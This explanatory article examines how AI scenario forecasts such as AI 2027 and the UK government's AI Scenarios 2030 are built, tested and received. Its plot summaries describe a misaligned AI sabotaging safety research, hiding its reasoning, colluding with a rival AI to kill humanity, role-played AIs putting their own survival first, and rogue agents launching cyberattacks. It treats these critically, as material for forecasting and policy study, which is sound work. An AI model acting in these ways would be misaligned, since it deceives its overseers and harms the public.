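# Scenario forecasts of transformative AI: how they are built, how they frame national security, and how they are received

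## What AI scenarios are and how they differ from forecasts

A scenario describes, step by step, how the future could unfold from stated starting conditions. Since 2021, researchers, governments and investors have written many scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) to argue about how soon machines might match human abilities and how that would affect jobs, governments and relations between states.

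A forecast is a claim about the future that carries a probability or a date and that people can later check, such as "There is a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030." A scenario is an account of how one event might lead to the next, and it may not give any probabilities. For example, a scenario might describe, month by month, how a company trains a powerful AI system, a foreign intelligence service steals it, and the company's government has to decide how to respond.

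Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that a decision-maker learns little from a probability alone, such as 20%, because it doesn't show whether any particular course of action would change it. They therefore recommend combining forecasts with scenario planning. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, under the researchers' direction and review.) A scenario shows where the decisions fall, but each uncertain step makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. Readers who find each step plausible can easily miss this.

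### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as a skilled human, but definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, though they also list several rival definitions. Some forecasters set the bar at the best human professionals rather than typical ones. Another group of researchers scores AI systems on tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reached 57% on that scale.

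These choices can move a date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median estimate was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor," a 69-year gap between two similar-sounding terms. Readers therefore need an author's definition of AGI to interpret a predicted date.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or more. Unlike AGI, which is defined by what AI can do, the term describes AI's effects, which may come much later. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may well spread faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist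 who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Many authors expect it to follow from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors give an example in *AI 2027* (2025). If human researchers halve the cost of training a given kind of model every year, and AI then makes this research 100 times faster, the cost halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, AI researchers would run into the same limits after about 18 to 37 days. The factor of 100 is illustrative, and much of the argument over AI timelines concerns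 how large the real factor could become.

### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) classifies scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. *The field of scenarios*, by Goeminne and Mutombo, matches these questions to predictive, explorative and normative ways of thinking about the future. According to FoAM's online guide *scenario methods*, the classification counts a forecast as one kind of predictive scenario. With AI, though, it helps to distinguish "scenario" from "forecast", because a long predictive scenario may contain dozens of forecasts, some good and some bad.

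*AI 2027* is the best-known predictive scenario about AI. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy," and it says it is not recommending anything. The story, which was drafted and redrafted period by period, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It makes many checkable claims. For 2026, it predicts that AI will draw 38 gigawatts of power worldwide, the stock market will rise by 30%, and 10,000 people will protest against AI in Washington.

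The title has caused some confusion. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, and that their median years, by which AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. For example, if someone gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027 and a 10% chance in each of the following eight years, the modal year is 2027 and the median year is 2030.

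Exploratory scenarios come in sets. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, built by combining six critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome but can't be settled in advance. By 2030, AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks in "Slow Burn", but outperforms experts at virtually all of them in "Take-Off". The office attaches no likelihoods to the scenarios and expects the real future to mix elements of all five. It also leaves out anything the UK government might do, which lets a department stress-test its own policy by adding it to each scenario and seeing how it fares.

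Even so, the office does make some predictions, and it is hard to see how it could avoid them. In its key findings, it claims that AI capabilities will continue to increase and expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced work. Any claim that holds in all five scenarios amounts to a forecast, and planners should examine it as one.

The clearest example of a normative scenario is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that also produced *AI 2027*. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the means as slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

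A recommendation of this kind still contains predictions. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the writing to Plan A, explained how this works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The authors stipulate that the United States makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart the United States when that would benefit them. The authors therefore have to predict how China would respond to a particular American offer, even though they do not predict that any president will make it.

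### From nuclear war to oil

Scenario writing of this sort began in the Cold War. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, wrote out how a nuclear crisis might begin, escalate and end. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so Kahn had no record from which to calculate its likely course, but he could help officials rehearse the choices they would face. Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events meant to focus attention on causal processes and decision points. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) still uses that definition. *AI 2027* makes a similar case for its own scenario, comparing it to the American military's practice of gaming out a conflict over Taiwan.

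Pierre Wack, who had headed planning at Shell's French arm, brought the method into business at the oil company. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that since the early 1970s their errors had become more frequent and sometimes enormous. Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte (2005), in *Three decades of scenario planning in Shell*, report that he also objected that forecasts tend to be wrong when people need them most.

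Shell's planners gave the company's executives several stories about the future. In some, oil-producing states restricted supply; in another, no crisis came and growth continued. When the oil embargo arrived in 1973, the executives had already thought through a disruption. The planners had not predicted the Arab–Israeli war that set it off, since, as Abdelwahed and colleagues note, the original scenarios dealt with producers' revenues and oil supply. According to a 2013 history of the method in Harvard Business Review, scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future.

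This story warrants some caution because it concerns one company, and much of it comes from Wack himself and from economists who later worked there. Scenario planners hope to counter tunnel vision and the habit of clinging to a first assumption, but Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that they succeed as mixed.

### The main documents

Writers on AI have produced both single detailed stories and sets of contrasting scenarios. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, four years before *AI 2027*. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes it as a single vignette that traces one detailed timeline, and drew on it when preparing its own set of scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents that set, which ranges from a plateau in progress to a rapid take-off and gives each scenario more than one ending.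 The UK Government Office for Science had prepared an earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit.

Two other documents come from people concerned with money or state power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* in February 2026. It is written as if in 2028, looking back at an economy that successful AI has damaged.

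| Published | Document | Author | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | *What 2026 Looks Like* | Daniel Kokotajlo | Predictive | To trace one detailed path for AI over five years |
| June 2024 | *Situational Awareness* | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Predictive and normative | To argue that AGI is near and that the US government should take charge of it |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Alexander | Predictive | To give a best guess at the arrival of superhuman AI, and to provoke rival accounts |
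| April 2025 (prepared in 2023) | *AI 2030 Scenarios* | UK Government Office for Science | Exploratory | To help officials test policies against five futures |
| July 2025 | *Advanced AI: Possible futures* | Özcan and colleagues | Exploratory | To inform policy decisions under deep uncertainty |
| February 2026 | *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | Citrini Research | Exploratory | To show investors how successful AI could harm the economy |
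| June 2026 | *AI Scenarios 2030* | UK Government Office for Science | Exploratory | To give departments an updated common baseline for planning |
| July 2026 | *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | Normative | To recommend a path to superintelligence and work out its steps |

The labels reflect each document's main purpose, but no single label fits Aschenbrenner's essays. He predicts a date for AGI and argues for a response to it, and a reader can accept the prediction or the proposed response without accepting the other.

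### How to judge each type

A prediction has to be accurate. The fair way to test *AI 2027* is to check its dated claims one at a time, since a single miss or lucky hit does not settle whether the whole story is right. The test also has to account for the authors' stated uncertainty. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks during 2027. The authors think it plausible that this could happen up to about five times slower or faster, so it might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. That range is honest, but it makes the pace of the story's most dramatic year very hard to refute.

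Most scenarios in an exploratory set will turn out wrong, and their authors know it. The set should instead be judged by whether it includes something close to the future that arrives, along with others different enough to expose weak plans. Abdelwahed and colleagues tried a version of this test with software that generates scenarios. They started it from the state of relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed each story at most five events. Three wars broke out among those countries over the next five years, and each appeared at the end of one of the generated scenarios. The researchers built their model after the wars had happened, which makes the result less impressive, but it still shows what success would look like for a set of scenarios that nobody has ranked by likelihood.

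Some scenario sets also leave out possible futures on purpose. The Government Office for Science left any largely benign future out of its first set because it wanted to give policymakers problems to solve. The Centre for Future Generations dropped the combination in which powerful AI models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows. It judged that misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, though it did not think the dropped combination was unlikely. Both choices make sense for testing policies, but a reader who assumes that either set covers everything that might happen will be too pessimistic.

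Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The plan would look poor as a forecast, but it is a recommendation, so the test is whether its steps would work if governments tried them and whether any alternative would go better. Critics can challenge it by finding a step that would fail. One reader tried to do this in a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, doubting that politicians would come to see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem by 2028 and asking why a government so worried about the AI companies would not simply take them over.

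## How a single detailed story is written

*AI 2027* is the long scenario whose writing process is easiest to study, because its authors published footnotes, background research and an account of how they worked. Some parts of the story rest on measured trends, while others are guesses they made because the story had to continue.

### The plot

*AI 2027* opens in mid-2025, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) look impressive in demonstrations but make too many mistakes to rely on. The fictional company OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. The authors measure the speed-up with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it.

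| Model | Date in the story | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Codes well under careful management | 1.5 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost matches the top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Outperforms the best human coders, faster and more cheaply | 4, rising to 10 by June |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Each copy does AI research better than any human | About 50 |

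The multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its normal pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

DeepCent starts about six months behind, and American export controls help hold China to about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In mid-2026 China's leader begins to nationalise AI research and pool it under DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

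By September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals other than those its developers tried to give it. When the researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some safety research tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage that work. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. The committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 when DeepCent is only two months behind.

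The story then splits into two endings. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and American officials come to depend on its advice. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a single system, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both countries, but the two AIs have struck a bargain for themselves, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, discovers what Agent-4 has been doing, shuts it down and builds more transparent models, and humans stay in control.

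### Writing forwards

Kokotajlo had used much the same method four years earlier in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He argued that authors write most stories backwards, choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future and aren't arranged to prove a point. He therefore wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had all happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year. For example, if companies spend heavily on chatbots in one year of such a story, the next year has to include whatever that money bought.

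Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* with only the years up to 2026 written, so that readers' comments could help him write the rest. He explained there that he meant to continue until the story reached a singularity, extinction or utopia. The published story stops before any of these, but *AI 2027* later reached the kind of ending he had planned.

Writing year by year made Kokotajlo notice how often he did not know what came next. At many points in *What 2026 looks like*, he admits, the next step seemed implausible to him, but he couldn't think of a better one and had to move on. He had to put something in 2024 to get from 2023 to 2025, whereas a forecaster who answers separate questions can leave out the hard ones. Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story, and he challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce an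 equally detailed story they had written in 2021. That is a fair reply to someone who claims they would have done better, though a critic can show that a prediction failed without making a rival one.

In an interview with Clara Collier for the magazine Asterisk, he described the essay as his best guess at a plausible continuation of each year and said he had never been confident that every detail would come true (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*).

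Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote *AI 2027* with Romeo Dean, who studied computer science at Harvard. They began with the period up to mid-2025 and wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. According to the *AI 2027* PDF, they did this "many times", until they had a story they found plausible. Starting again takes a lot of work, but it lets authors fix an early chapter when they find a problem with it while writing a later one.

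The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. For the slowdown ending, the authors wanted a more hopeful conclusion from roughly the same premises, so they looked for the most likely route to a future in which humans stay in control. They admit in a footnote that this was harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. This meant writing partly backwards, which Kokotajlo had warned against in 2021. The two endings therefore shouldn't be read as equally likely results of the committee's vote. The authors prefer the choice to slow down, but they don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

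### The research and the rewriting

Five research supplements support the story. They cover computing power, timelines, takeoff (how fast AI improves once it automates AI research), the goals AI systems might develop, and security. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed independent forecasts on timelines, takeoff and revenue. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander credits the supplements with turning a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution", and complains that many readers missed them.

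Some numbers in the story are calculated, such as the size of Agent-3's workforce, and others are judgment calls. If OpenBrain spends 6% of its computing power on running a model of Agent-3's assumed size, it can run about 200,000 copies at 30 times human thinking speed. The authors then judged that this workforce would speed up research by a factor of only four, because coders are just one of the things research needs. A footnote describes this multiplier as an "uncertain best guess", but in the main text the two numbers appear close together and look equally well supported.

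Over 100 people commented on the drafts, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. (On the group's About page, the figure is "hundreds".) The authors thank Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that human-level AI is near, among others, so they did not consult only people who agreed with them. But a list of names doesn't show what the reviewers objected to or what the authors changed in response. After publication, the group offered $100 to anyone who found an error, and at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds about a forecast enough that they would have written a substantially different story.

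Alexander then rewrote his four co-authors' text in a more engaging style. They joke that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Because he was restyling content they had already written, the vividness of a scene is a poor guide to how much evidence supports it.

### Tabletop exercises

The authors also drew on tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems in an imagined crisis. The scenario's front page gives their number as approximately 25. The AI Futures Project writes on its *About Us* page that "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of people informed the scenario, and that the group has run over 30 in total. The figures may date from different times.

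A game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. The story starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the model. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Adler describes a session he played with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the players pursued their characters' goals and the AI became more capable. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team guided the game. In such games, the facilitator often has to decide on the spot whether a player's move succeeds.

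Adler rolled dice to determine his AI's values and got a character that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose. How often the AI turns against people in these games therefore depends partly on the odds the designers gave each set of values, so a count of AI takeovers would reveal little about the real risk.

Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war. These results can't confirm the forecasts in *AI 2027*, because the game takes its opening position and its pace of AI progress from the scenario. The games are more useful for learning how people respond to one another, since a player can refuse an offer that an author writing both sides of the negotiation would have expected to work.

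Adler also points out that a real superintelligence would probably come up with better plans than his. Players can perhaps imitate a president or a chief executive reasonably well, but the exercise becomes less informative just as the AI becomes the most important character. The group has since revised the game. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance uses a version that starts in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee, and adds a role for the press.

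RAND runs shorter and more tightly scripted games. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, with 50 players in total. In each two-hour game, ten to sixteen people play senior members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack of unknown origin has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Whatever the players decide, they learn in the second turn, set a week later, that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack.

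Because every group faces nearly the same crisis, RAND's researchers can compare how different people handle it. In all four runs, players argued over who was responsible and found that the best responses to different culprits conflicted. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to mobilise forces in case it also moved against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had, they needed China's immediate help to lock down computer networks. They therefore wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks. This finding is useful for understanding what officials would need to know, but it is not evidence that a rogue AI is likely, because the designers put one in the script.

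RAND has repeated the format many times. Rich Girven says his team ran 52 games across nine scenarios in about a year. A later study, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers ten games about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants. Intelligence Rising, an independent game in which players represent states and AI companies, has an even longer record in a single format. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 of its games, but they relied on the experience of the facilitators, who may remember the dramatic games best.

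### From security levels to a stolen model

AI 2027 turns research into plot in its account of the theft of Agent-2, which starts from a 2024 RAND study on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The study defines five security levels. A company at level 2 can resist low-priority attacks by capable hackers. At level 3 it can resist leading cybercrime groups and disloyal employees, and it needs level 4 or 5 to keep out a determined state.

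In early 2026 OpenBrain is at security level 2, which AI 2027 treats as typical of a fast-growing company with about 3,000 employees. About 5% of its staff work on security, but the company mostly blocks measures that would slow research. It reaches level 3 by the middle of the year, which is still too low to stop Chinese intelligence.

The authors next had to choose when China would steal a model from OpenBrain. China's leaders expect OpenBrain to detect a theft and tighten security, so they may get only one chance. Taking Agent-1 would mean giving up the chance of a better model, but if they wait, OpenBrain may become too secure. In the story they wait for Agent-2, which triples the speed of research.

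AI 2027 also examines whether a thief could get the files out of the datacenter. Agent-2's weights take up about three terabytes. Using an insider's credentials, the attackers copy about 4% of the weights from each of 25 servers. At just under one gigabyte per second, each piece takes a couple of minutes to send. The combined traffic is about a quarter of what the datacenter can send, so it avoids a major spike. The whole operation takes less than two hours.

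The bandwidth figures show that the theft is feasible, but not that China would attempt it in February 2027 or that the president would respond with cyberattacks. Those are judgements, and much of the later plot depends on them. The stolen model helps DeepCent stay close behind OpenBrain, and OpenBrain's narrow lead is the main argument for continuing to use Agent-4. If OpenBrain had reached security level 4 a year earlier, the committee might have had much more time to investigate.

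### Where extrapolation gives way to judgement

AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest. That part mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic progress and test scores. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research from 2027, so the later forecast depends on estimates of how much faster progress becomes.

They consider April 2027 the last point at which their predictions are even close to robust, so the original exercise starts there. They expect governments to start considering extreme measures after that. By October they are guessing at the strategies of AI systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

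AI 2027 aims to be concrete, so it stays specific even as the evidence runs out and its authors have little confidence in the details. For instance, it names the type of contract through which the Defense Department hires OpenBrain, but its authors admit in a footnote that they are "not at all confident" it is the most likely one.

Some of these choices affect the ending. In March 2027 OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in written English and instead pass much richer internal signals from one step to the next. Humans can't easily read these signals. The authors concede that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English. People would then notice misalignment more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

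A single storyline also leaves out surprises. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Larsen once worked, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Suppose 20 unrelated events could disrupt AI development, each with a 5% chance of happening. An author is right to leave out any one of them, since it probably won't happen, but the chance that none of them happens is only about 36%. MIRI adds that surprises can delay AI by more than they can hasten it. Firm regulation could delay AI by years, while a hardware breakthrough can shorten only the time that remains. A story made of likely steps will therefore tend to move too fast, even if its author has judged each step well.

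### Does writing the whole story expose gaps?

The authors claim that "painting the whole picture" made them notice questions and connections they had not considered before. The theft supports this claim, because to give it a date they had to ask which model a spy agency would wait to steal. Separate forecasts of AI capabilities and company security could both be accurate without anyone asking that question.

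Alexander also says that after working on the scenario, he came to expect that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did. But he had also been reading the supplements and talking to his co-authors, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from writing the story.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), a later paper from the group, describes a clearer case, in which writing out a proposal as a story revealed that one step relied on verification technology that did not exist yet. The plan needed an earlier step to develop it. Steps that come before the things they depend on are much easier to notice in a chronology than in a list of separate proposals.

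Other gaps remained after the redrafting, exercises and reviews. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that only one side in the race ending gains extraordinary powers from AI. Consensus-1 can design and release a dozen plagues, but humans have no comparable defences, even though the same technology should have transformed medicine and security. *AI 2027* offers a partial answer, since by 2030 Consensus-1 has no rival AI and governments no longer act independently of it. But then the ending works only if nearly every useful defence depends on a single AI, which is a much stronger assumption than that the AI could make a virus.

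A mistaken premise is also hard to catch when writing forwards, because every later chapter assumes it. In the original scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. At the start of 2026, several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead, and the AI Futures Project published an alternative story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only a month. This smaller lead would change the committee's dilemma over Agent-4. If OpenBrain paused for two months, both American companies would overtake it before DeepCent caught up, so a deal with China alone would no longer make it safe to stop.

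## One detailed story or several contrasting ones

Someone writing a single story has to settle every open question, such as the size of OpenBrain's lead, before starting the next chapter. A writer who can't tell whether the lead will be one month or a year can instead write a story for each. Governments and think tanks often do this, and they have a standard method for choosing which stories to write.

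### How to build a set

Planners start by listing the drivers, the factors that might shape the outcome. For AI, these could include the supply of chips, public opinion and relations between the United States and China. They then rank the drivers by importance and by uncertainty, and keep the ones that rank high on both, which are called critical uncertainties. An ageing population matters a great deal to a health ministry, but demographers can predict it fairly well, so it belongs in the background of every scenario. It is much harder to predict which company will have the best AI model in 2030, but the ministry may not care.

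Next, the planners choose two or more values for each critical uncertainty, such as "free models match the best commercial ones" and "commercial models are far ahead". They list every combination of values, discard the contradictory ones, and pick a few contrasting ones from the rest. Then they write a narrative for each. This procedure, called morphological analysis, makes planners consider combinations they might never have thought of.

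For its first set of scenarios, prepared in 2023, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and settled on five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Two extreme values for each gave 32 combinations. The team compared each extreme with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

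The 32 combinations cover every mixture of extremes, but none of the five 2023 scenarios chosen from them scores above 3 for global cooperation on the Government Office for Science's five-point scale. An official could use the five to test a policy against rivalry between states, but not to check whether the same policy would be wasteful in a cooperative world.

### What changed in the British set

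The office kept this framework for *AI Scenarios 2030*, its 2026 set, and again assumed no policy response from the UK government. It rewrote the evidence and all the narratives. After comments from reviewers, it separated job losses from adoption, which raised the number of uncertainties to six. One can easily occur without the other, since a hospital might use AI in every department and still employ as many nurses as before.

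| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What sets the scenario apart |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Organisations limit what AI may do, few people lose their jobs, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Freely available models nearly match the best closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
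| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Humans stay involved in most work, and allied countries share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The United States and China race, developers neglect safety, and AI systems conceal their goals |

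The first two scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both score 1 for capability. Slow Burn scores 3 for access to AI and 4 for security, while Open Frontier scores 5 for access and 2 for security. An official can compare them to see how much harm might come from wider access even if AI is no more capable.

Take-Off has no such counterpart. Its AI is extremely capable, poorly controlled and developed in a race, so readers can't use the set to judge whether AI this capable would be safer if countries cooperated. That is probably the comparison that a reader worried by *AI 2027* would most like to see.

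Augmented Growth is the only scenario with entirely new themes. The Government Office for Science had left largely benign futures out of the first set, and added this scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

The office's expectations have also risen, even though it gives no forecast. In "AI Disappoints", the least capable future in the 2023 set, AI has improved only somewhat since the early 2020s. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Both futures score 1 for capability because the score marks the bottom of the range the office considered plausible at the time, so the scores don't show how far the bottom has moved between the two sets.

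### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations built its set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, using more uncertainties and sharper definitions. Its researchers listed 25 parameters and kept nine, dropping those that mainly act through another parameter, such as a global recession, and those that mainly follow from another, such as job losses. They turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For instance, "automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, and a "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors.

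Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers. Rather than assess each set, the researchers looked for incompatible pairs and triplets of answers. This is efficient because rejecting one pair eliminates 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, but it also means that one doubtful judgement can remove many possible futures.

For example, the Centre for Future Generations eliminated 128 combinations by ruling out those with an arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research. It reasoned that governments would be unlikely to make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research brings. This is a forecast about how governments behave. Two governments might instead start racing years before AI research is automated, because each expects those gains and fears that the other will get them first.

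Another rule excludes more futures than the Centre seems to have intended. It rejects any future without an international treaty in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone else and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These two conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but both are true if a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone. The rule therefore also excludes a large Chinese lead, which European officials might well want to plan for.

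The researchers sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios, each with two endings: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The scenarios are based on two variables: whether progress is gradual or fast because AI automates research, and whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or spread among competitors. These variables give only four combinations, so other parameters must also help distinguish the scenarios.

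In Plateau, developers run short of high-quality data and investors lose patience. In early 2027 a leading company, FrontierAI, bets on one last training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In the first ending, the new model is only slightly better. AI stocks crash, but people keep using cheap, familiar tools, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary part of life. In the second ending, the model succeeds. Four months later a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards against misuse, which anyone can download. A research collective breaks the safeguards in December, and criminals use the altered model to attack retailers and local governments.

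The scenario with the better technology has the worse ending, which makes the pair more instructive than a simple contrast between success and failure. In *AI 2027*, the fork depends on how ten people vote on what to do with Agent-4. Here it depends on whether FrontierAI's training run works, which no government can decide, so policymakers have to prepare for both results.

A second ending also lets authors present both sides of a disagreement instead of choosing one. The Centre for Future Generations first assumed that the arms race in its scenario would lead to open conflict. Some of the 20 experts it consulted thought the two sides might act more cautiously and remain divided for a long time, so the Centre wrote both endings.

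These experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the Centre used that project's projections of computing power as an upper guide for its own. Agreement between the two documents is therefore not independent confirmation.

### Why detail makes a story less likely

Suppose there is a 30% chance that China steals an American AI model next year. The chance that China steals a model *and* the president retaliates with cyberattacks can't be higher than 30%, because both can happen only if the theft happens. Each detail an author adds either lowers the probability of the whole story or leaves it unchanged.

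People often feel the opposite. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group gave the higher estimate, even though both events had to happen. An invasion gives the two countries a reason to break off relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. A good scenario gives such reasons for nearly everything that happens in it.

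The probability of a whole story is the chance of the first step times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Story with 4 steps | Story with 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 60% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% |

Most readers would call a step "likely" whether its chance was 80% or 95%. But a ten-step story has about a 60% chance of coming true if each step has a 95% chance given the steps before it, and only about an 11% chance if each step has an 80% chance.

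The 11% figure is also too low if the steps share a cause. Suppose the chance of each of ten steps depends on whether AI can do most AI research within a few years, and there is a 50% chance that it can. Each step has a 95% chance if it can and a 65% chance if it can't. Any step taken alone then has an 80% chance, but the whole story has about a 31% chance, almost three times the figure for independent steps. Nearly all of that 31% comes from futures in which AI can do the research. In a case like this, it makes more sense to argue about the shared premise than about each step separately.

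### Which figure fits *AI 2027*?

According to Sarma and colleagues, sceptics of detailed stories argue that individually plausible steps can form an implausible whole, and supporters answer that critics of a detailed story at least have to say which step they doubt.

The sceptics can point to the many conditions behind the race ending in *AI 2027*. It depends on an enormous speed-up in research, a theft that keeps China close behind, models that no longer reason in English, a misaligned Agent-4 and a committee that keeps using it. If any of these is missing, that ending either doesn't happen or needs a different explanation.

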